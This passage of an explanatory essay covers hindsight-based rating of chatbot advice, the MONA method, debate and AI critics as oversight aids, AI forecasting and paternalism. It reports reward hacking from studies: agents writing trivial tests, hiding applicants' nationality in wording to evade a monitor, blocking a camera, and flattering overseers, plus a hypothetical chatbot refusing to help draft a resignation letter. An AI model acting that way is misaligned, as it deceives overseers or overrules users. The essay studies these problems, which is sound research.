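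Knowing the result also makes it seem more predictable than it was, an error called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

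Replications of the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025.

If the bias is real, a rater who has just read that the brother complained to their mother may feel that any sensible chatbot would have predicted it, and mark draft A down for missing something nobody could have known. In Fischhoff's experiment, three of the four groups given an outcome for each event were given a false one, and it influenced them too. Once people have read an ending, the facts that fit it seem more relevant, so raters will probably find a wrong simulation convincing as well.

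A developer could reduce both biases by showing raters the range of outcomes instead of a single one. A rater who reads that 92 of 100 such patients survive and 8 die judges the decision by its odds, without a particular death to distract them.

### What a simulation can leave out

Some users never notice the harm, such as those a chatbot has persuaded of something false, so a simulation of what they will see and feel would not reveal it to raters either. A simulation that included facts the user never learns could reveal it. For a man who wrongly thinks his neighbours are following him, it would have to show the neighbours going about their ordinary business. But the simulator would then need to have the information that he is mistaken, and a model with that information could have told him in the first place.

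The shopping experiments contain a milder example. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A cost $950 and B cost $770. Both had adjustable racks, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A, which scores 770/950, or 0.81, under the paper's rule. The simulation then confirmed that A had adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which reveals nothing about the options the customer did not choose. The sister has the same problem with draft B. Oracle hindsight would solve it for dishwashers, because somebody can look up all three.

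The outcome shown to raters can also leave out effects that come later. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps into the future misjudges the difference between two ways of advising by at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible benefit per step and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the maximum error is 3.1 if the rater sees ten steps and 0.05 if the rater sees fifty. The bound shrinks fast because of the assumption that later events matter less and less. It is therefore of little use if a message to an estranged brother goes well for a year and then causes a lasting break.

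The proof also assumes that the simulated future is accurate. Liang and colleagues rely on the simulation being independent of the chatbot's reply, since the simulator is not given the sales talk, but the simulator can still share the chatbot's general assumptions. If the same model writes draft A and simulates the brother, and it has learned in training that long apologies mend families, both the draft and the simulation will reflect that mistake. In the shopping tests, the chatbot's own model worked well enough as a simulator because the outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a feature.

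Simulating people's reactions is harder. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that invents people and simulates how they would respond to a change in a product or policy. In a preregistered test, four AI models judged the same cases with and without the simulation. The simulation did not improve their answers by the six percentage points required for success. It helped most when the models could learn least from the decision's title. This is somewhat encouraging because raters would also want help in those cases, but the test did not involve human raters.

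*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which trained assistants on conversations with simulated users, also recommends using simulation to prepare for tests with real users, not to replace those tests.

### Waiting for the real outcome

The alternative is to ask people later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbot providers should offer at least one optional mode that is trained and tested for long-term well-being. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, even though no single answer would get a bad rating.

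They describe three kinds of training signal. The easiest to collect is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to consider another person's perspective. This is still a foresight judgement, and somebody would have to check that the features predict better outcomes. A harder option is to train a model on past conversations to predict how an unfinished one will turn out. The hardest is to follow up with people and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret.

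Follow-up answers are hard to turn into training data. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a month and then reports a regret has given the developer one answer about 30 conversations, which Anderson and colleagues call the credit-assignment problem. A company would also need about 3,200 follow-up answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version reduces regret from 10% to 8%. A popular chatbot could quickly collect that many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but few users will answer a questionnaire about last month's advice, and those who do may not be typical.

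There are also objections of principle. Following up on users' private lives invites surveillance, and a company that trains a chatbot for users' long-term good has to decide what that good is. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that users should be able to overrule the chatbot or leave the mode. They also point out that companies already train on signals such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

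No leading chatbot company appears to have published an account of training its models on how advice turned out weeks later. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google wrote in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (November 2026) that research on long-term effects rarely influences the goals, data or tests that developers use to shape models. This is partly because researchers cannot easily separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a user's life.

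Denton and colleagues draw a warning from the systems that recommend videos and posts. The companies that make these systems found that clicks and likes were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, and began to optimise for "long-term value". They mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back, but people also come back out of habits they would like to break. A delayed measure can therefore be as misleading as an immediate one. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, for instance, people grew more attached without becoming any healthier.

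### Hindsight for agents

Developers of AI agents can get outcomes more easily, because a computer often reports the result of an action at once. Several methods from 2026 use such reports in training. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores a recorded action twice, once with the result that followed and once without it. The result might be that the agent now holds an apple in a simulated house, or the page that opened when it clicked on a product while shopping for a navy shirt in a simulated shop.

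*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses a "hindsight teacher", a version of the model that sees the result, to train a "student" that sees only what the agent knew at the time. The student learns to make similar judgements, so the finished agent needs no information from the future. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) similarly uses what a model learns from looking back at completed tasks to train it to form expectations before its next step.

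All three replace the lay rater with a model and take the consequences from the agent's environment. The agent can learn from them that a click led to the wrong page, but not whether the person who receives the shirt will like it.

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes giving the simulation to the user instead. People would explore several simulated futures before approving an agent's action, so they wouldn't have to work out the consequences in their heads. This would show them what might happen after the action, as well as what the action itself would do, which an approval screen can already state. The paper offers a framework and examples, but leaves open whether users would make better decisions with it.

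### Rewarding steps that look sensible

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend almost the opposite of judging in hindsight. They worry that agents carrying out long plans will learn to get a high reward in ways their developers would not want, known as reward hacking. An agent that learns from the final result may discover a plan that no human understands and that only appears to succeed. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step for how promising it looks to an overseer, never for its later results.

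In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r(now) + expected later rewards

Under MONA it chooses the action with the highest value of

r_I(now) + r_A(now)

where r_I is any immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer is not. An agent can still learn a long plan, provided that each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

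Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. Thorough tests get an approval of 0.9, but the program passes only 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests get 0.8, because each is correct, and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary training rewards the total, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the agent learns to write thorough tests, because the reward for the first step is only the approval of the tests.

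Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The agent trained in the ordinary way got higher rewards than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on good tests that it had never seen. Both agents had received the same feedback on every step.

In a second experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and as "leaving very little disposable income" for an English one. The MONA agent did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

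The monitor contributed little to that result, since the outcome was much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The result came from the short horizon, which gave the agent no reason to prepare a hint for its own later decision.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block it, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all, but an agent that planned a moderate distance ahead often still didn't block the camera.

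### The price of approval

MONA gives up any good plan that the overseer cannot appreciate. In the second game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for agents far more capable than their overseers. They do not recommend it for present-day systems, whose tricks developers can usually still detect and correct.

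MONA also doesn't help when a single step is the problem. In the programming experiment, an agent could still cheat by writing a program that just listed the expected answers. A flattering reply is also a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot cure sycophancy. The agent still has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Draft A would get high approval under MONA for the same reason it got a thumbs-up.

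The two groups' results conflict most directly in another version of the loan experiment. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the decision's score as the approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the application looked good. This method closely resembles hindsight simulation. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in its tone again, because this led the copy to make decisions that scored better. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and they rank simulated outcomes among the less safe ways to produce approval.

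This failure differs from the success in the shop mainly in what the outcome measured. A customer who needs an 8K television is well served if the television is 8K, so there was little room for a trick. The score for the loan decisions left out the rule against using nationality, so breaking that rule counted as an improvement if it raised the score. Outcomes are a good corrective when they measure what the developer cares about and the AI cannot tamper with them.

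Judging in hindsight therefore works best for single pieces of advice whose results are quick and easy to check, especially where the reply itself can raise false hopes. For long tasks in which the agent could influence the measurement, it is better to have a person approve each step beforehand, provided they can follow it. If the sister's agent were rewarded whenever her brother came to lunch, it might learn that he comes soonest when it hints that their mother is in poor health. A rater who saw only the outcome would see a successful lunch, but anyone who read the message beforehand would have stopped it.

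A developer might also use outcomes to train the overseers instead of to reward the agent. Programmers who saw how their earlier solutions had performed went on to catch more of a coding agent's errors. Annotators might similarly learn which kinds of message tend to go unanswered, and could then judge new drafts without seeing the results. But raters who practise on a faulty measure of success will learn to predict that measure. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market supply the approval, and point out that its traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high score and so reward the trick.

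## Can lay people judge systems that know more than they do?

MONA, in which a person approves each step of a plan in advance, protects people only while the approver can follow the steps. Ordinary ratings have the same limit. AI models already do some work that their raters could not do themselves, and the models are still becoming more capable.

### The argument from capability

The best-known argument that human feedback will fail as models improve is in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. It predicts that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and warns that this could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, a campaign can try thousands of messages on voters and keep the ones that win votes. Trial and error is much less useful to a voter who wants to know whether the candidate would make society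 better, because the effects take years to appear and are hard to recognise even then.

Applied to lay ratings, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers can train a model towards a goal only as far as they can measure success, and for most advice and plans they measure whether people approve.
2. More capable models find more ways to win approval, including ways that do nobody any good.
3. Their plans become longer and depend on facts that raters do not know, so raters get worse at telling good plans from attractive ones.
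4. People do not improve the measure as fast as models learn to exploit it.

If all four are true, approval can stay high while the results get worse.

Longer plans are harder to judge, even when their individual steps are no harder. If a rater judges each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the rater has a 60% chance of judging every step of a ten-step plan correctly, and an 8% chance for a fifty-step plan.

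Unfamiliar plans also make it riskier to pick whatever looks best. Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its real quality plus a random error, both following a bell curve, and a developer keeps the most impressive of 100 answers. The real share of its apparent advantage is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer looks about 3.5 points better than average and is about 1.8 points better, so half of its apparent advantage is real. If the subject becomes so unfamiliar that the error has a standard deviation of 3, the chosen answer looks 7.9 points better but is only 0.8 points better, a tenth of its apparent advantage. It is still better than average because this example assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. If whatever makes an answer attractive also does harm, the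 chosen answer can be worse than average.

Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing abuses and improving the measures, as they have long done with misleading exam results, profits and crime figures. But he thinks the repairs will eventually become too complicated for anyone to judge directly, so people will have to choose those by measurable results too. In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman objects that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo most of the damage. Christiano also thinks people will most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and his argument describes how things would go wrong if they did not.

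### Longer tasks, and tasks that are hard to score

AI models are completing longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

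METR describes its original tasks as mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. A program can check the results, so a rater's opinion matters little. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, the AI agents did substantially worse.

The 2026 update added tasks that need human judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that developers cannot yet leave every hard judgement to an AI.

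Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar division, with acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train on the results. Both findings fit Christiano's premise that models improve fastest where people can measure success.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of how long a task models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's estimates therefore do not show that lay people now face very long plans in ordinary life, and people may have longer to prepare than METR's trend suggests. But a model does not have to be good at long plans to write one that a lay rater will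 approve.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A common reply to the capability argument is that people can check work they could not have done. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but most can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. If checking is always this much easier, raters can judge the outputs of models far more capable than they are.

The reply holds best for a proof written in a language such as Lean, where a computer checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A lay person can then trust the proof without understanding it. Someone with some mathematical knowledge still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem people wanted to prove, but the statement is short even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

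Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an AI whether to open a second shop and receives a confident 40-page plan. She can check the sums, the rent and whether the council requires a permit much faster than she could write the plan. But she cannot look up whether enough customers will come in the third year. To judge that, she has to forecast it herself, probably with less information than the AI had.

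Lay checks are therefore more useful for rejecting plans than for approving them. One impossible figure is enough reason to reject the bakery plan, and the owner may well find it. To approve the plan, she would have to be sure it had no fatal flaws, including kinds she has never heard of. A government policy is harder still to judge, because it affects people the rater has never met and other events also influence the results.

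Even easy checks help only if people make them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that a programmer could have recognised as dangerous. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers from the model after RLHF, although they could see the evidence.

### A model between lay people and experts

Researchers cannot easily test whether people can judge a model that knows more than everyone, because nobody could check the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed working with a model that knows more than some people but less than others. For example, lay people might try to get sound medical advice from a model, using any help except a doctor's. Doctors would then check how far the advice fell short. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's knowledge lies between that of the two groups.

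Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version of this question in 2022. Non-experts answered difficult exam questions and questions about long stories they did not have time to read. They could discuss the questions with a chatbot that often made mistakes. With its help, they clearly outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. They treated the chatbot as an unreliable source and questioned it, which most raters do not do before rating an output.

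However, the chatbot's mistakes were not deliberate, and nobody had trained it to win the participants' approval. The design also gets harder to use as models improve, because researchers need experts who know more than the model. Those experts must also agree on the right answer, and the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies did not.

### Two advisers who disagree

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another way to help human judges, called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

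Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story the judges could not read, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing one adviser. In a similar experiment in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found people were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

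Khan and colleagues' work also gives the capability argument some support. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that their judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and so became less accurate. A chatbot would normally argue for the answer it was trained to consider right, so it would mislead people less often than these advisers did. But people would probably find a more capable chatbot's wrong answers harder to reject.

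The debaters in those experiments helped partly by quoting a text that the judges could not see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters have no such text, debate is not consistently better for AI judges than answering directly.

Later experiments removed that advantage and looked at what people already believed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and reports that human judges were 70.1% accurate with debate, while AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

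*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 lay participants on ten scientific and technological subjects. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants first chose between two specific statements, for instance about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser instead.

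| Help and way of deciding | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second, fourth and fifth rows were statistically significant. The single adviser did not help at all, and it is the closest of these setups to ordinary RLHF, where the rater's only adviser is the model being rated.

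But people were still often wrong after a debate. The percentages in the second row correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% they could get by tossing a coin. The debate mostly undid the effect of the false beliefs. Votes did better, and discussing the question after the debate did not help.

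Confidence predicted correctness better here than in the coding experiment, where programmers felt almost as sure of faulty code as of correct code. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with confidence of 85 or more out of 100. A developer could keep only these high-confidence answers, but that would mean discarding nearly three quarters of all answers.

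AI judges gained less from debate than human judges did, but they had less room to improve. Commercial models that had not been told to hold a false belief were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The human and AI figures can't be compared fairly because the researchers had balanced the human groups to include many people who were wrong.

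### Criticism written by an AI

A simpler form of help is a second AI that points out faults in the first one's work. In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by William Saunders found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic for computer code that caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

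These reviewers were programmers, and in most recent work the judge is an AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a weak model can give better training rewards to a stronger one when it also hears from a critic. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which weaker AI models tried to oversee stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it failed more often in every game as the gap grew.

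Training on debates could make the debaters more honest or merely more persuasive. According to a review by Carro and colleagues, one group found in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Another group's debaters became better at mathematics but learned to exploit their judge.

### From known answers to unknown consequences

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers. Researchers need these answers to score the judges. Debaters need them too, because the honest debater wins by pointing to something the judge can recognise as true, such as a quotation from the story or a photograph of Concorde.

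If two models debated the sister's drafts, one might argue that a long apology reopens the quarrel and the other that a short greeting seems cold. Neither would have information about what the brother had told his family. Hearing both arguments would probably make the annotator less sure of draft A, which is somewhat useful. But the debate could not establish which draft would bring a reply, and the more persuasive model might convince the annotator to choose the worse draft.

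Debate should be more useful when the fact the judge lacks already exists and a debater can show it. A critic could have told the sister that her agent's guest list included her brother's former wife, and it could tell the bakery owner that the plan counts the same customers twice. Both are mistakes about the present that lead to harm later, and pointing out such mistakes could prevent many bad consequences without anyone predicting the future.

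To test debate on real forecasts, researchers could have lay people predict events with and without a debate, then score both groups once the outcomes were known. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues did something close to this in 2024, with ordinary AI assistants instead of debates. Among their 991 participants, who predicted public events, those who could consult a forecasting assistant were 23% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped. So AI help can improve lay people's forecasts, at least about subjects in the news.

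### How well AI models forecast

A developer could also give raters a forecast, such as a 20% chance that a message like draft A gets an answer within a month. AI models now forecast well enough to make this a serious proposal.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI models and people on questions about future events, drawn from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated data such as share prices. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that models had overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to twenty-second in a year. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better).

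By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from the company Cassi AI. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the institute also accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

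Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a newer comparison that used people and bots from the same season. Ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, finishing about 12 points behind the professionals.

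On public events, the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people and better than the lay people who rate chatbots. That does not mean they can predict what one brother will do equally well. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which sums up many people's bets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that no forecaster had clearly beaten that price, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested (527). The brother's reply has no betting market, and there are few public records of what happened after similar messages.

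Raters would also need a different kind of forecast, one that compares what would happen if the sister sent draft A with what would happen if she sent draft B. Only one of these will ever come true. Past messages could mislead the forecaster. Long apologies will get more replies if they mostly come from people who are already close to making up, even if the length itself doesn't help.

Someone must also think of the right question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench covers only yes-or-no questions and that no benchmark measures the work that comes before a forecast. A rater who asked whether the brother would accept the lunch invitation could get an excellent forecast and still overlook the former wife.

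### A forecast from the system on trial

The easiest way to get a forecast is to ask the chatbot that wrote the answer. But if raters prefer answers that are predicted to turn out well, training will reward the chatbot for optimistic predictions. Suppose draft A has a 30% chance of getting a reply. A chatbot that predicts 90% will probably get more thumbs-up than one that predicts 30%, and RLHF will then teach it to exaggerate.

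Training the forecaster on results instead gives it a reason to be honest. Under the Brier score, claiming 90% when the true probability is 30% brings an average penalty of 0.57 (0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9²), while reporting 30% brings 0.21. This works only where somebody collects the results. A forecaster trained on replies received within a month would have no such reason to be honest about how a family will get along in ten years.

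Accurate forecasts can also mislead if they predict the wrong thing. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Christiano considers an AI that chooses actions by predicting which ones will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thinks this would probably stop it from killing people. But the videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because people could not understand the facts needed to see the problem. Shulman recalls Christiano's earlier warning that such an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano replies that most ways of doing so would leave early hints that a weaker AI could recognise, though this would not stay true forever.

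It is therefore safer to have a separate model make the forecast without seeing the first model's arguments for its answer. But an AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude run by a program that guides its research (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026), so it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot that wrote the answer.

A developer could look for such shared errors by testing the forecaster on messages whose results are already known. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of superhuman accuracy based on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. If the model has already read the brother's complaint to their mother, it will predict that complaint very well, so the developer would have to use new messages and wait for the replies.

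## Which questions are lay people the right judges of?

Even with a perfect forecast, the sister would have to choose which draft to send. Suppose an AI could tell her that draft A has a 20% chance of bringing her brother to lunch and a 30% chance of starting another quarrel, while the birthday greeting will almost certainly do neither. She would still have to decide whether the chance of a lunch is worth the risk of a quarrel. An expert on families may know how such messages usually turn out, but not how much this brother matters to her.

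### Three judgements in one rating

Suppose Daniel, a chemistry teacher, asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job and make furniture for a living. Anyone who rates the answer is judging what will happen if he leaves, how good or bad that would be, and who is entitled to decide.

Expertise mainly helps people predict what will happen. An adviser who has followed many small workshops might know that 40% of those like Daniel's still support their owner after three years. Daniel probably doesn't know this, and neither does a lay rater.

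How good the result would be depends on Daniel. If he would gain g by succeeding and lose l by failing, both compared with staying, leaving is better on average when the chance of success is above l / (g + l). If he would gain twice as much as he would lose, the chance must be above a third, so 40% is enough. A colleague who dreads debt, and would lose as much as she would gain, needs a chance above 50%, so she should stay even though the same 40% forecast is right for her.

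Experts can help a little here too. People whose workshops failed can tell Daniel what it was like, and psychologists can warn him that disappointment tends to fade sooner than people expect. But they cannot tell him how much weight to give security.

Daniel has the right to decide to resign, even if the adviser is sure he will regret it. If his wife would have to pay the mortgage alone, she has a claim to be heard, and the adviser's figures don't change that.

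A developer can find out which of these judgements two raters disagree on by giving both the same forecast and asking them again. If they now agree, they had been predicting different results. If they still disagree, more expertise about workshops will not resolve the disagreement.

The case for lay judgement is strongest when people rate advice about their own lives. Daniel knows how he feels on a Sunday evening before school, and he will live with the results of the advice. A paid annotator comparing two answers to his question has neither advantage.

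### The right to make a mistake

Philosophers use "paternalism" for interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) gives the basic argument for it, which is that nothing counts against stopping someone from doing themselves harm when it is possible to stop them. Liberals reply that a policy of interfering does more harm than good in the long run, or that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results.

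In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds both kinds of argument in John Stuart Mill, and points out that the first, which relies on people knowing their own interests, can establish only a presumption against interference. The experiments in which people followed a misaligned adviser and still called it helpful weaken that presumption, because they show people misjudging their own interests. They do not affect the second argument, which relies on a right to choose, because a person does not lose that right by choosing badly.

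Many liberals accept a milder form, soft paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it permits the state to interfere only when necessary to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In Mill's example, a passer-by may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge. If the man knew the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let him.

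A chatbot that warns Daniel he will lose his summer pay if he resigns before July is acting like the passer-by. One that refuses to help him write his resignation letter because teaching is a secure profession is overruling him. A developer could also overrule him less visibly, by training the chatbot on the ratings of career advisers who all value security. It would steer every user towards caution without refusing anything.

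Correcting someone's values also requires choosing whose standard to use. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes the person's own standard from someone else's. If Daniel wants to leave so that he can see more of his children, an adviser who objects that furniture makers often work at weekends is appealing to Daniel's own standard. An adviser who objects that a pension matters more than Daniel thinks is using a different standard, and needs some further reason why Daniel should accept it.

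### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers and economists try to both respect people's wishes and correct their mistakes, by asking what people would want if they were informed. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for B because he wrongly thinks it is the best. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. A doctor who explains this leaves Ron's aim of getting well unchanged.

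Harsanyi argues that ethics should be based on informed preferences. He also thinks people want real success and real affection, not just the belief that they have them. On this view, if a chatbot persuades a user of a conspiracy theory and the user gives it a thumbs-up, that rating counts for little, even if it is sincere.

But Harsanyi leaves the final judgment to the person. If a drug user concludes after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he cannot resist it. Harsanyi also accepts a decision to continue if the user has considered it just as carefully. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred being in pain to being unable to think clearly. A doctor could have told him what the drugs would do, but would have had no medical grounds for calling his choice an error.

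Being informed does not require knowing the future. Harsanyi asks only for a list of likely scenarios with reasonable probabilities, which a good forecaster could give Daniel.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a version of a person who has complete knowledge and reasons flawlessly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. On Railton's account, something is good for Lonnie if his fully informed self would want him to want it. This differs from what the informed self would want for itself, because Lonnie needs more information and the informed self does not.

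One objection is that such an adviser might be too unlike the person. Norlin (1995) reviews the philosopher Connie Rosati's version, in which the adviser needs empathy to know how it feels to have a friend who constantly points out your faults, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser recommends. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate two very different lives and still have a settled character on which to base a preference between them. Norlin replies that this is a problem only if the adviser must know everything, and that an account based on what the person is capable of knowing might still work.

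David Sobel raised other difficulties in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author discuss on the forum LessWrong. Daniel's informed self at 35 may disagree with his informed self at 60, and it is unclear which should prevail. An informed self that had experienced far better lives might even decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The post applies these objections to AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One possible answer is to simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and bargain. That might give an AI a good enough estimate of what someone values, even if it fails as a definition of their good.

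David Enoch raises a third objection, that supporters of the theory have no reason to idealise at all. It makes sense to repair a watch because the correct time does not depend on the watch. But if something is good for a person because they want it, there is no independent fact for better-informed wants to match. Sobel (2009) answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information shows people what an option is really like. Someone testing ice creams cleans their palate between flavours to taste each one properly, without supposing that there is a correct favourite.

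These objections matter most when the choice would change the person. After ten years in a workshop, Daniel may care about things that mean nothing to him now, and *On the limits of idealized values* argues that no hypothetical self can settle what he should value unless he lets it. The objections matter much less for Ron and Lonnie, who each lack one fact. Most of the rating errors a developer could correct also come from a missing fact. The developer can supply that fact and ask the person again, without having to imagine an all-knowing adviser.

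### Standards for an assistant

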